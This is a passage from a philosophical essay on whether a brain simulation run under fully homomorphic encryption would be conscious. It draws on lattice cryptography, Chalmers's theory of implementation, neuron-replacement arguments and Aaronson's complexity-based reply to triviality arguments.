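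The algorithm threatens no system in use. A review group of 21 cryptographers estimated that breaking current standards this way would take at least a 302-digit number of quantum operations, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Anthropic nevertheless said that the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones, as The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports. This distinction is important for FHE. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, believes the algorithm affects BFV and CKKS but not GSW, a much slower scheme that relies on plain LWE, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers*. This account is second-hand, but it fits how the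 schemes work, since CKKS relies on ring-LWE for its security.

A bank can largely ignore an attack that helps only at enormous key sizes. Such an attack could matter to the encrypted brain, because that thought experiment concerns what is efficient in principle as keys grow without limit. But whoever sets up the thought experiment can also choose plain LWE and accept the slower run. No known algorithm, ordinary or quantum, solves plain LWE efficiently at the settings cryptographers rely on.

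### The program is in plain sight

The evaluation procedure takes a readable description of the function it computes, so an observer of Drucker's machine could read the simulator's source code, including its comments. They could find the ciphertext that holds the voltage of neuron 4,017 and follow it into the next update. In the toy scheme, adding 1 to the ciphertext 714 gives 715, which decrypts to 0 instead of 1, so an outsider could even flip the bit that records whether a neuron fired without learning its value. Encryption hides the data, but the program is still plainly a brain simulator, which people overlook when they picture the encrypted run as a meaningless shuffling of symbols.

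How much the observer learns about the person depends on where the programmers put the brain's wiring. If they write the strength of every connection into the program, anyone can read it. Today's encrypted language models mostly work like this. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the model's architecture, its weights (the numbers it learned in training), the length of the input and the running time as public. Only the user's text and the values computed from it stay encrypted. A brain simulator built the same way would expose whatever a person's connections store, presumably including long-term memories, and would hide only what the person was currently thinking and perceiving.

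The programmers can instead put the connections into the encrypted data. The crude neuron of the previous section computed ab + bc + ca. Let u, v and w be encrypted bits that record whether each of the three connections exists. The neuron's new state is then

(ua)(vb) + (vb)(wc) + (wc)(ua) (mod 2)

If all three bits are 1, the circuit is the old neuron. If w is 0, it is a neuron that fires only when a and b both fired. The observer sees eight gates instead of five and cannot tell which neuron it is. On the scale of a brain, the observer would know that the machine was simulating a brain and the maximum number of neurons and connections it could have, but not whose brain it was or what it perceived.

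### Hiding the program as well

A *universal circuit* takes the description of a program as part of its input. If U is such a circuit, P describes a program and x is the data, then

U(P, x) = P(x)

The key holder encrypts P together with x, and the machine evaluates U. The basic component is a gate whose type depends on four encrypted bits. For inputs a and b it computes

t₀₀(1 + a)(1 + b) + t₀₁(1 + a)b + t₁₀a(1 + b) + t₁₁ab (mod 2)

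For any a and b, exactly one of the four products is 1, and it selects the matching t. The gate computes XOR if the four t bits are 0, 1, 1, 0, and AND if they are 0, 0, 0, 1. Further encrypted bits select which earlier results go into each gate. The overhead is moderate in theory, since a universal circuit for programs of up to s gates needs on the order of s log s gates.

An observer of this machine learns only a maximum size for the program and the number of steps it runs. The machine might be simulating a brain, forecasting the weather or adding zeros. Aaronson's word "gobbledygook" describes this version much better than it describes ordinary FHE. An argument that relies on nobody being able to tell what kind of computation is running has to use this version.

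*Program obfuscation* scrambles a program so that anyone can run it but nobody can see how it works. It differs from a universal circuit under FHE in who can read the output. An obfuscated brain simulator could report a headache in plain English that anyone could read, while hiding the activity that produced the report. An encrypted simulator would output a ciphertext of the same sentence. Buterin's *Introduction to Fully Homomorphic Encryption* lists FHE as a possible ingredient of obfuscation. One way to combine the two is to add a small obfuscated program that contains the secret key and decrypts only the finished output of a correct run.

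### The same operations whatever the mind does

The machine computes both branches of every decision, as it did for the neuron that either resets or leaks. It also runs loops for the maximum number of rounds. Suppose an unencrypted program repeats a calculation until the result settles, which usually takes 12 rounds and never more than 40. The encrypted run always does 40, and an encrypted bit keeps the result unchanged once it has settled.

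Looking something up in a table also becomes laborious. To fetch entry k when k is encrypted, the machine touches every entry:

data₀·(k = 0) + data₁·(k = 1) + … + dataₙ·(k = n)

Each bracket is an encrypted 1 if the equation holds and an encrypted 0 otherwise. Buterin gives this formula for a user who wants a server to return one record without learning which. Encrypted language models have the same problem each time they produce a word. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) explains that the number of the chosen token (a word or piece of a word) stays encrypted, so the machine cannot use it to look up the list of values that represents the token. The paper's method avoids sorting and finding a maximum. It also places similar tokens next to each other in the vocabulary, so a small numerical error tends to produce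 a related word instead of an unrelated one.

Fan and colleagues had to remove choices of this kind from Llama 3. At each layer, the model turns a list of scores into proportions. An ordinary program first finds the largest score and subtracts it from the others. The encrypted version instead subtracts a number that the programmers chose beforehand, using trial runs on unencrypted text. It then repeats a doubling step a preset number of times. A score outside the range the programmers planned for can spoil the result.

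The machine running the encrypted brain therefore carries out the same sequence of operations whether the simulated person is asleep, frightened or doing mental arithmetic. The numbers in memory change with the mind's activity, but the machine always handles them in the same order. If the person dies, the machine continues at the same pace until it reaches the planned number of steps. Measuring its running time or electricity use would not help an observer, because its behaviour depends only on ciphertexts and public material, which the observer can already see. Whether such a fixed schedule could matter for consciousness is a separate question.

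### Computation without a visible pattern

*Representation biases* shows that looking for readable patterns in a system's activity can mislead even without encryption. In one example, a small network learned to output two features of its input, one linear and the other highly nonlinear. It computed both perfectly on new inputs. Yet in the layer just before the output, the linear feature explained more than 50 per cent of the variation in activity and the nonlinear one only about 5 per cent. Under a standard method of comparing networks, this one looked almost the same as networks that computed only the linear feature, and very different from networks that computed only the nonlinear one.

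The complicated feature in that network left a faint pattern, but an encrypted run leaves no trace of the hidden data that an outsider could efficiently find. The paper's argument about encryption is conceptual, not experimental, but the mathematics of FHE is enough to support it. If a researcher recorded every value in the encrypted brain and found only noise, that would not be evidence against the presence of a brain simulation.

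It is harder to say whether the encrypted values represent anything. Under the practical test the paper adopts, a pattern of activity represents something if researchers can reliably decode the content from it and if changing the pattern changes the system's behaviour in the expected way. The encrypted brain passes this test for someone with the key. An outsider can change a ciphertext, as with 714 and 715, but can neither decode it nor read the resulting behaviour. The paper adds that an encrypted representation of a complex thought has meaningful parts only in the sense that the right, highly nonlinear decoding would recover them. The same is true of codes that assign an arbitrary label to each whole thought, so the existence of a decoding is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

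### What encrypted runs cost

Encrypted simulation is recent. In 2024, Kholod and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet used FHE in computational physics. They simulated a steady flow, which suits FHE about as well as any simulation could, because each step needs only addition, shifting and multiplication by fixed numbers. Rounding the data for encoding, encrypting them and performing each operation all introduced errors. They left open how far the method would extend to more complicated algorithms, and a brain simulation, with its thresholds, would certainly be one.

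Language models have since provided harder tests. They consist of *transformers*, networks in which each layer compares every token of a text with the others, using divisions and exponentials that CKKS can only approximate. *MOAI* (2026) reports results for a 12-layer version of BERT, an early language model, with inputs of up to 128 tokens. Encrypted evaluation averaged 9.6 minutes per input on ordinary processors and 2.36 minutes on a graphics processor. The averages are over 256 inputs, so the whole set would have taken about ten hours on the graphics processor.

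Fan and colleagues ran a far larger model, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. A single Nvidia H100 graphics processor took 366.4 seconds to pass a 128-token input through all 32 layers, and needed 58.9 gibibytes of memory. An earlier method, adapted to the same model and hardware, took 1,651.9 seconds. Fan's team found that in one layer's matrix calculations, the earlier method spent 28 of 44 seconds converting the public, unencrypted weights into polynomials. Storing the converted weights saves time but uses more memory. *AEGIS* (2026) gives an example from BERT in which storing them cut one calculation from 354 to 270 seconds.

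The 366.4 seconds works out to about 2.9 seconds per input token. This is not the time needed to generate a reply token, because the machine processes the whole input together and each new token would require another pass. The model's weights take up about 16 gigabytes, which an H100 can read in about 5 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for 128 tokens takes about another 5. An unencrypted run should therefore take 10 to 20 milliseconds, which makes the encrypted run roughly tens of thousands of times slower. That is a smaller slowdown than the factor of nearly 700,000 that Joye measured in 2022 for a small network under TFHE, although the schemes and hardware are too different for a strict comparison. If an unencrypted brain simulation ran in real time, a slowdown of 30,000 would mean that one second of the simulated person's life took more than eight hours to compute.

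## Whether the encrypted run is the same computation

Suppose that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness, and that the plain run is conscious. Then the encrypted run is conscious too if it carries out the same computation. Whether it does depends on what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation.

On the loosest account, a system implements a computation over some period if a function assigns a state of the computation to each physical state that occurs, and the physical states cause one another in the order the computation specifies. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs this account from an argument by Hilary Putnam. The function is called a *decoding map*. For a plain run, the map assigns 0s and 1s to voltages in memory. For an encrypted run, the map is decryption, and the correctness of the encryption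 scheme guarantees the right order. The encrypted run therefore meets this standard, but so do rocks and walls, so meeting it proves very little.

Chalmers keeps the map and adds two conditions. The transitions must be reliable, so that the system would enter the right state however it had reached the previous one. They must also include every transition in the computation's rules, even those that never occur. A film of a calculator adding 7 and 5 shows the right states in the right order, but it would show 12 whatever keys you pressed.

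In *On Implementing a Computation*, Chalmers holds that a physical system implements a computation if its states fall into groups, one for each state of the computation, and the right causal relations hold between the groups. Whenever the rules take the computation from one state to another, being in the group for the first state must reliably cause the system to enter the group for the second.

### One encrypted AND gate

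The toy scheme with the key 101 provides a small test case. Its AND gate multiplies two ciphertexts. Let G₀ be the group of ciphertexts that decrypt to 0, and G₁ the group that decrypt to 1. A particular run might only ever multiply 509, which is a 0, by 714, which is a 1. The causal account also asks what the gate would have done with other inputs:

| First ciphertext | Second ciphertext | Product | Remainder | Group of the product |
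|---|---|---|---|---|
| 509 (0) | 305 (0) | 155,245 | 8 | G₀ |
| 509 (0) | 714 (1) | 363,426 | 28 | G₀ |
| 714 (1) | 305 (0) | 217,770 | 14 | G₀ |
| 714 (1) | 1,223 (1) | 873,222 | 77 | G₁ |

Every row follows the rule for AND, because the remainders multiply.

As defined, though, the groups include numbers that are too noisy to multiply reliably. For example, 363,426 belongs to G₀, but multiplying it by 714 gives an encryption of 1 instead of 0. Allowing only inputs with a remainder of 10 or less fixes this, because two such remainders multiply to at most 100, so the gate always gives the right result. In a full-size scheme, refreshing returns each product to low noise before the next multiplication, apart from rare failures. Chalmers allows this restriction on inputs, since his definition need not cover physical states that the system cannot reach. Ordinary computers need a similar allowance,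 because a voltage halfway between high and low counts as neither 1 nor 0.

What holds for one gate then holds for the whole simulator. If F is the circuit that computes the next brain state, F* is its encrypted version, and c is any low-noise encryption of a brain state,

Decrypt(sk, F*(c)) = F(Decrypt(sk, c))

This equation also covers brain states that the simulated person never enters, so it is very hard to satisfy. Chalmers considers a computation whose state has 1,000 components with ten possible values each. Each of the 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states must lead to the right successor, and he puts an arbitrary system's chance of meeting all these constraints at less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰. An encrypted run meets them all because the scheme's algebra works the same way for every state.

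Nobody without the key can list the members of G₀, but the account requires only that the groups exist. Its defenders also cannot easily reject G₀ as an unnatural grouping. Chalmers does not object on that ground to the similarly strange groups that Putnam's rock needs, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could settle what has a mind. In discussing a different problem, he suggests that a uniform causal mechanism might have to underlie each transition. The encrypted gate would meet that condition, since it multiplies every pair of ciphertexts by the same procedure.

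An observer cannot choose the key to fit a preferred interpretation. Under the wrong key 89, the ciphertexts 714 and 509 both decrypt to 0, but their product leaves a remainder of 39 and so decrypts to 1. The gate would turn two 0s into a 1, so it is not an AND gate under that key.

In the toy scheme, however, one other grouping does work, which sorts the ciphertexts by whether the numbers themselves are even or odd. The product of two numbers is odd only when both are odd, so multiplication is an AND gate for these groups as well, and anyone can see which group a number belongs to. Under this reading, 714 is a 0 and 509 is a 1. Whether a fresh ciphertext is odd depends on the random multiplier q, so the simulator's gates are working on random bits. The reading also lasts only until the first refresh, because whether the new number is odd has nothing to do with whether the old one was. This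 second reading is harmless to the causal account, because Chalmers expects any complex system to implement many computations at once. But it means that knowing the machine implements AND is not enough to determine which bits the gate is working on.

### What the parts of the machine respond to

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini defends a stricter, mechanistic account of computation. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) summarises it as the view that a computational state is defined by its causal role within a mechanism, not by an observer's label. In the paper's example, engineers call a high voltage in a transistor "1" by convention, but whether that voltage opens a gate or drives another transistor depends on the device.

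The encrypted gate fits this account less well. An ordinary logic gate responds the same way to all voltages in the high range, because each switches the next transistor on and the output returns to a standard level. No component of the encrypted machine responds the same way to 714 and 1,223, although both encrypt the bit 1. Multiplying them by 509 gives 363,426 and 622,507. Refreshing lowers the noise of these products but does not turn them into the same number, and no switch opens because a hidden bit is 1. A mechanist could therefore say that the machine computes with long numbers, since its parts respond to their digits. On this view, the hidden bits have no role until somebody attaches a decrypting device that prints a word or moves an arm.

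A defender of the encrypted gate can reply that changing a hidden bit has the effects it should. If you add 1 to 714, the hidden bit flips, and later hidden bits change exactly as they would in the plain simulation. The hidden bits thus affect one another in a lawful way, but unless the key is in use, their effects don't stand out from those of the ciphertext's other digits. This seems a real difference between the two runs. It counts against the encrypted run if some part of the machine must be able to respond to a computational state as such, but the causal account does not require that.

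Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argue that mechanistic accounts still leave too much to the observer, because the physical facts alone do not settle which states to distinguish, where the system ends or how to map its states to a computation. The encrypted gate supports their claim about the system's boundary, since including the decrypting device changes what the mechanist would say. It gives less support to their claim about the mapping, because the public key in the machine's memory determines which secret key is the right one, even though nobody can feasibly work out that key.

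Other accounts require computational states to represent something. Ma and Kanai describe one by Horsman, Stepney, Wagner and Kendon, on which computing means using a physical system to model an abstract one, by encoding inputs and decoding results. FHE fits this pattern. The key holder encrypts a 1 and a 0, the machine multiplies the ciphertexts, and the key holder decrypts a 0. On this account the gate computes AND for the key holder, but it is unclear whether it still does if nobody ever decodes the result. A functionalist who adopted the account would have to say that a simulated person's headache depends on how somebody else uses the machine. Chalmers leaves representation out for other reasons. Somebody can build a machine with randomly chosen rules even if it has no sensible interpretation, and he thinks meaning is too poorly understood to serve as a foundation for computation.

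### Thousands of values in one ciphertext

The account so far is too permissive because it treats each state as a single unit, even though a brain has parts. Chalmers compares a machine that outputs zero for every input with one that tests whether each input number is prime and then outputs zero regardless of the result. Under this account, the first machine implements the second if it also keeps a record of its inputs and has a dial with enough settings. His solution is the *combinatorial-state automaton* (CSA), whose state is a list of components, such as one for each neuron. A rule for each component determines its next value from the current list. To implement a CSA, a system needs a separate physical region for each component.

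Gate-by-gate encryption meets this demand because the machine stores each bit of the emulated brain in a separate ciphertext, in its own part of memory. With the key fixed, the hidden bit cannot change unless that part changes. Packed ciphertexts do not meet the demand, because under CKKS 16,384 voltages share one pair of polynomials and every coefficient depends on every voltage. No neuron has its own part of memory, so on a strict reading the packed run does not implement the CSA of neurons, even though it calculates the same voltages up to small errors.

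Secrecy is not to blame. Suppose a plain program stores two voltages, 3 and 1, as their sum and difference, 4 and 2. It has to multiply them by 2 and 5, which it stores as 7 and −3. It can do so without separating them:

new sum = (4 × 7 + 2 × (−3)) / 2 = 11

new difference = (4 × (−3) + 2 × 7) / 2 = 1

The results represent 6 and 5, the correct products. The program encrypts nothing, yet neither memory cell belongs to either neuron. Anyone who rejects the packed encrypted run because it lacks separate regions must also reject this program.

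Dropping the demand altogether would be a mistake. Suppose a system passes through a series of structureless states that match the successive states of a whole brain. We could define "neuron 1 is firing" as the set of all the system's states that stand for a brain in which neuron 1 fires, and do the same for every other neuron. The system would then satisfy every neuron's rule despite having no interacting parts. As Chalmers points out, the conditions for implementing a CSA would reduce to the weaker conditions that CSAs were meant to improve on.

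Chalmers leaves room for cases between these extremes. Computers with virtual memory, for example, move a value from place to place, so its region is not fixed. He suggests that such a machine implements a more complicated CSA in the ordinary way, with separate regions, and that this CSA stands in a suitable mathematical relation to the original. For packed encryption, the more complicated CSA is the arithmetic on coefficients, and the relation is decryption followed by unpacking.

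This helps only if "suitable" excludes relations that themselves perform the computation. A diary of someone's sensory inputs is also mathematically related to their brain states, because you could compute the brain states by running the simulation on the diary. A reasonable restriction is that decoding a state must not take more computation as the run gets longer. This rules out the diary but not a compact encryption scheme. A 630-bit TFHE key is also far too short to make up for missing transitions among billions of simulated neurons.

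Size also helps to distinguish an encrypted run from some false implementations. Chalmers admits that his account still allows false implementations in which every component stores a copy of all the components from the previous step. With three components, such a system triples in size at each step and is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps, whereas ciphertexts in a bootstrapped run stay the same length.

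Independence between components can also mean that each can be changed separately. Anyone with the public key can add to a packed ciphertext an encryption of the list that has 5 in place 4,017 and 0 everywhere else. This raises one voltage by 5 and leaves the others as they were, whatever their values, although nearly every number in the ciphertext changes. But the structureless system may have no single operation that switches neuron 1 on from every starting state and leaves the rest alone. Mallah, in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, likewise proposes information-based criteria for the independence of components.

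So the demand can survive in a weaker but more complicated form. Separate regions are easy to check with a wiring diagram. A separate operation for each hidden value is a more abstract kind of independence, and a critic may say that a mind needs physically distinct parts. That critic could accept a simulation under TFHE, which keeps ciphertexts separate, and reject the same simulation under packed encryption. Separate regions may not fully protect against trivial cases, since Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, suggests that finite CSAs without inputs still allow such cases. Miłkowski (2011) objects instead that the CSA account gives too little weight to what a system actually implements. An encrypted machine most directly implements ciphertext arithmetic, including refreshes that have no counterpart in a brain, and implements the brain simulation only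 through that arithmetic.

### Encrypting a simulated brain one neuron at a time

A defender of encrypted minds can try to avoid these disputes by adapting the argument about silicon chips. David Chalmers devised that argument for brains and chips, and the version for encryption below is not his. Start with a plain simulation of a person who is describing a sunset, and change it in stages:

1. Put one simulated neuron in a box that contains the secret key. The box encrypts incoming signals, works out the neuron's response under FHE, and decrypts the outgoing signal.
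2. Do the same to every other neuron. All the signals between neurons are still readable.
3. Choose two connected neurons and remove the decryption and re-encryption between them, so that the signal passes from one to the other as a ciphertext.
4. Repeat this for every connection, until only the signals from the simulated senses and to the simulated muscles are readable.

The encrypted parts are slow, but the rest of the simulation can pause until they finish, so the timing within the simulation doesn't change. If the encryption scheme is exact, the person describes the sunset in the same words at every stage.

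The argument needs three premises. The first is that the plain simulation is conscious. The second is that experience can neither disappear because of one small change nor fade while the person still sincerely reports that it is vivid. The third is that each change preserves the functional organization on which experience depends. If all three are true, the simulation at the end of stage 4 is conscious. Removing the last decryption and taking away the key would produce Drucker's machine, but this further step has its own problems.

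The premise about organization is the weakest, and it becomes doubtful at stage 3. Through stage 2, encryption changes only what happens inside each neuron, much as replacing the neuron with a silicon chip would. Every neuron still sends readable signals to the same neighbours, so anyone who accepts the chip argument has little reason to object. Stage 3 removes those readable signals one by one, leaving the connections only as relations between ciphertexts. The AND gate example did not settle whether such relations count as the same organization.

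Unchanged behaviour cannot fill this gap. One could also replace each neuron with a table of responses, then merge neighbouring tables until a single enormous table remained, and the person would still describe the sunset in the same words. Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* describes such a table, known as Blockhead. Most functionalists deny that Blockhead has a mind, because its internal organization is wrong. The encrypted simulation has a better claim to having a mind, since decryption would recover every internal state of the original. But that claim assumes the hidden states are real states of the machine, which the argument was supposed to help establish.

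An opponent still has to explain what happens to the experience during stage 3. It would be odd for it to vanish with one connection among billions. If it fades, the opponent can say that the person's beliefs fade with it, because a belief is also a functional state. On this view, the mind would shrink while its words stayed the same, so there would be no sincere believer who was wrong about their own experience. Mallah offers his "partial-brain argument" against neural-replacement arguments in general. In such an argument, someone might remove a brain's neurons one by one and feed the remaining ones the signals they would have received. The remaining neurons behave exactly as before, yet when none are left there is no experience, so at some point it must have vanished or faded. If experience can fade in this case, its fading under encryption is less absurd than it first seems.

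Pelczar argues that a system's mental properties depend only on how its output surface responds to its input surface, whatever lies between them, so Blockhead would not trouble him. On his view, the merging in stages 3 and 4 would not change the system's mental properties, because the readable inputs and outputs remain. Removing the last decryption might change them, because the machine would then take in and give out ciphertexts, and its surface would behave differently from a brain's. So even his view, the most permissive about a system's internal workings, does not readily imply that Drucker's machine would be conscious.

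### Intrinsic computational functionalism

In a recent version of functionalism, which they call intrinsic computational functionalism, Ma and Kanai try to specify exactly when a computation belongs to a system itself. They set two conditions. It must be possible to specify the relevant property without an observer's labels, and the property must be evident in how the system responds to interference. A triangle's angles, for example, meet the first condition because they stay the same however you draw the axes around it.

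*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, by the same two researchers, separates implementation from *intrinsic realization*. Suppose an observer cleverly codes a system's states so that they follow the steps of some computation. The system may then implement the computation, but it realizes it only if the coded states are the system's own, meaning that the differences between them affect how it behaves. The paper calls a division of a system's physical states into groups *intrinsic* if

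- physical processes inside the system carry it from group to group;
- interventions change the groups, and what one can read out of the system, in lawful ways;
- the resulting structure does not depend on how anyone labels the variables;
- causal role, and not meaning, distinguishes the groups;
- the present group, together with any input and intervention, settles the next group.

A machine M then realizes the organization of a brain B if both have intrinsic groupings and one can match their states, inputs, interventions and readouts one to one. If h matches the states, and Δ is the rule for going from one state to the next, the match must satisfy

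h(Δ_B(s)) = Δ_M(h(s))

for every relevant state s, and it must continue to hold under each matched input and intervention. The readouts must agree as well. The main result is that if some property Q of conscious experience depends only on this organization, and M realizes the organization of B, then Q(M) = Q(B). The proof is only a few lines long, because the result follows almost directly from the definitions, as the paper acknowledges. The hard questions are whether experience really depends on such organization and whether a given machine has it.

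The paper does not apply its conditions to encryption, but the hidden groups of a gate-by-gate encrypted run seem to meet most of them. Multiplying and refreshing ciphertexts are physical processes, and the present hidden state determines the next one as long as the noise stays low. The public key in the machine's memory determines each ciphertext's group, so one can specify the groups without an observer's vocabulary, although nobody can feasibly sort ciphertexts into them. The clever observer's code fails because its states need not behave properly when something disturbs the system, but hidden bits do behave properly if the disturbance replaces one low-noise ciphertext with another. Random damage to one coefficient of a packed ciphertext, however, can corrupt thousands of voltages together, whereas flipping one digit in a plain run's memory changes one digit of the simulation.

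*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* uses a small example to show how much interventions matter. At each step, register x takes the old value of y, and register y takes the old value of x XORed with an input u. An ordinary machine with two registers realizes this system. An unfolded circuit, which has a new component for every time step, gives the same outputs, but no single component corresponds to y throughout. Holding y at 1 means clamping one register in the two-register machine but setting a series of components in the unfolded circuit. If experience depends on lasting components, the unfolded circuit does not have it.

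With a single encryption key, the machine can keep y in one register, and anyone can clamp it by repeatedly writing an encryption of 1 there. Even in a packed ciphertext, one can clamp a single voltage by multiplying the list by a mask that is 0 in that place and 1 elsewhere, then adding the desired value. The paper also accepts that a system's natural units may be mixtures of hardware variables, which suits packing. A leveled run with a chain of keys comes closer to the unfolded circuit. An encryption of 1 under one key does not reliably decrypt to 1 under the next, so clamping y requires a different ciphertext at each level. Two ways of encrypting the same simulation might therefore get different verdicts.

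The paper's second theorem covers CKKS, which gives only approximate results. If two systems differ in organization by less than ε, and the relevant property of experience is stable with constant L, then the property differs by less than Lε. A CKKS simulation could drift into different thoughts than the plain run and still have nearly the same organization, so under this theorem the kind of experience could stay the same even if its details changed.

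The harder condition is the paper's requirement that readouts fit the system's own physical organization. If every number in memory counts as a readout, then 714 and 1,223 are different states, and the most detailed intrinsic description of the machine describes ciphertext arithmetic, not a brain. The brain appears only in a coarser description that groups ciphertexts by their hidden bits. The paper does not say which level of detail matters for consciousness, and leaves open the possibility that one system could be conscious at several levels.

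Whether the coarser description belongs to the machine itself depends on whether decryption counts as a readout when the machine has no key. The defender can cite bootstrapping, in which the machine repeatedly runs the decryption procedure on its own ciphertexts and could not continue otherwise. The critic can reply that each of these decryptions produces another ciphertext, which no part of the machine can distinguish from an encryption of the opposite bit.

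## Whether the hidden mind depends on how the machine is interpreted

The encrypted machine's memory can be interpreted as the state of a simulated brain only under a decoding map, which here is decryption with one particular key. Critics of computationalism have long argued that almost anything can be interpreted as simulating a brain, or as performing any other computation, under some map. If these arguments, known as triviality arguments, are right, the existence of such a map for the encrypted machine is no evidence that it is simulating a brain.

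### Rocks, walls and waterfalls

Hilary Putnam claimed in 1988 that every ordinary open system realizes every finite automaton, which is a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?* (Stoica 2023) sketches a short proof. Suppose a rock never returns to exactly the same physical state over ten seconds. It can then be matched to any computation of ten steps. Every state the rock passes through during the first second counts as the computation's first state, every state during the next second counts as the second, and so on. Under this mapping, the rock goes through the computation's states in the right order. The proof assumes only that the rock never repeats a state, so the same method would let the rock count as a word processor or a brain.

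The philosopher John Searle similarly claimed that some pattern of molecular movements in the wall behind him has the same structure as WordStar, an early word processor. He concluded that nothing is a computer in itself, and that observers assign computations to things.

Chalmers's demand for reliable transitions, including those that never occur, excludes the simplest of these maps, but not all of them. As Stoica recounts, Chalmers showed that a system implements every automaton without inputs if it never repeats and has some property that stays constant during a run but could have had many other values. Each value stands for a different starting state. Peter Godfrey-Smith extended the argument to automata with inputs and outputs by changing the layer that connects the system to its surroundings. Encryption and decryption form such a layer, so a defender of the encrypted brain needs to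 say what makes them better than the layer that would let a rock count as a mind.

Aaronson offers an answer in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), using Niagara Falls as his example. The laws of physics take each of n possible starting states of the water to a different final state. For any reshuffling σ of the numbers from 1 to n, we can label the i-th starting state i and its final state σ(i). Under this labeling, the waterfall computes σ, which might be a table of chess positions and good moves.

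But to win a chess game with the waterfall, you would need efficient ways to turn a chess position into a starting state of the water and to read a good move from the final state. Aaronson thinks any procedure that did this would itself be solving the chess problem. He conjectures that for every chess program that uses a waterfall, another plays equally well without one, in similar time and memory. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would need a detailed theory of waterfalls, but it is hard to believe the conjecture is false. It also explains, without mentioning observers, why the waterfall has nothing to do with chess.

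Complexity theorists had already faced a version of this problem. They call a problem in a class complete if a *reduction* can turn every other problem in the class into it, which makes it at least as hard as the others. For P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, a reduction that could itself use polynomial time could solve the original problem without using the target, so every problem in P would count as complete. Theorists therefore use weaker reductions, usually limited to about log n bits of working memory for an input of size n. Aaronson concludes that a claimed equivalence between chess and a waterfall is empty unless someone can demonstrate it in a model of computation too weak to play chess or simulate the waterfall. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) restates this reply in much the same form.

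### The encrypted run under the same test

The encrypted run easily passes the test for somebody with the key, who can encrypt a starting brain state, let the machine run for a million steps, and decrypt the result. Encrypting and decrypting take no longer for a million steps than for one, so they cannot be doing the simulation. Decryption under learning with errors (LWE) even satisfies the strict version of the test, because it needs very little working memory. The key holder learns something from the machine that they could not have worked out with so little effort, which is not true of someone who interprets a waterfall as playing chess.

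Aaronson's moral requires that it be "possible to exhibit the equivalence", which is ambiguous when the machine is encrypted. A short, fast reduction from the brain simulation to the encrypted machine exists, but a person without the key cannot exhibit it, because finding it means breaking the encryption. The requirement could therefore mean that an efficient map exists, or that someone can efficiently find one. The argument about waterfalls does not settle which of these matters, because presumably no efficient map from chess to the waterfall exists, so the waterfall fails both versions.

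Aaronson admits that an encoding can supply the answer to a problem. Factoring, for example, would be trivial if numbers always arrived as lists of their prime factors. Someone who prefers the second reading might say that the key also supplies answers, like labels that already contain the chess moves. But a 630-bit key is too short for that, and the key holder chose it before anyone had computed the brain states it decodes.

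### Three tests of a decoding map

A decoding map can be suspicious because its description is very long, because it takes very long to apply, or because it is very hard to find. These properties come apart when one compares a rock, a plain run and an encrypted run:

| | Rock | Plain run | Encrypted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | A table of the whole history, or a simulator with the person's starting state | A guide to the layout of memory | The same guide, a decryption program and a key |
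| Time to apply the map once known | Short with the table; otherwise as long as the simulation | Short | Short |
| Difficulty of finding the map | About that of running the simulation | Ordinary reverse engineering | Infeasible without the key |

Suppose that a brain state takes a trillion bits and the simulation has 10,000 steps. A full table for the rock would need ten thousand trillion bits. A much shorter map could get the time from the slowly cooling rock and then run a simulator for that many steps. But this map must contain the person's starting state, because the rock does not, and it must do all the computing itself. The rock's map is therefore always either enormous or slow, and it contains the person in both cases.

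The encrypted run also has a slow map. Its public key normally determines the secret key, so a very short program could try every possible secret key until it found the right one, then decrypt. That program would run for longer than the age of the universe, but including the 630-bit secret key in it would make it fast. No comparably small addition would make the rock's map fast. A test that requires the map to be both short and fast therefore accepts the encrypted and unencrypted runs and rejects the rock.

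If a computation's reality depended only on how easily people could find it, there would be a better case for saying that the rock runs the brain than that the encrypted machine does, even though somebody built the machine for that purpose. Anyone who can run a brain simulation can write down the rock's map afterwards, a large but feasible job. Nobody without the key can feasibly find the map for the encrypted run. This ranking could also change without any change in the machine. If Chen's quantum algorithm for LWE had worked, encrypted brains would have become discoverable in April 2024, including any that had stopped running years before.

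Someone could still hold that a map counts only if it is findable as well as short and fast, which would exclude both the rock and the encrypted run. But shortness and speed already exclude the rock, so requiring findability needs a justification other than the triviality arguments.

### Weighing minds by their keys, or asking for a short proof

One suggestion from online discussions of the case is to accept that the encrypted mind exists but give it less weight. Its *measure*, roughly how much it counts among all the minds there are, would halve with every additional bit of the decryption key. A 630-bit key would reduce it by a factor of about 10¹⁹⁰. The idea is appealing because it treats all objects alike. The rock would also have a mind, but if the map needed to interpret it as one were a trillion bits long, its weight would be negligible.

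At 10⁻¹⁹⁰, however, anyone could ignore the encrypted mind as well. Switching to a longer key to guard against better attacks would make the person inside count for even less, although every decrypted thought would be the same. The proposal also gives this drastic penalty only when it is combined with a limit on the map's running time, and that limit needs its own defence. Without it, only the map's length matters, so a program that searches for the key is a legitimate map, and it can be short because it doesn't contain the key. The encrypted mind would then be penalised only for the few bits needed to describe the search and decryption.

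A second suggestion uses proofs instead of maps. To prove to a friend what the product of two twelve-digit numbers is, you could write out the long multiplication, or you could give a shorter proof by using a calculator your friend trusts. Similarly, a machine would genuinely simulate a person if facts about its physical states and laws let you prove facts about the simulated person, such as her favourite flavour of ice cream, more briefly than you could from scratch. A pebble's states do not shorten the proof, because proving that the pebble's motions mean "vanilla" would require working out the simulation anyway.

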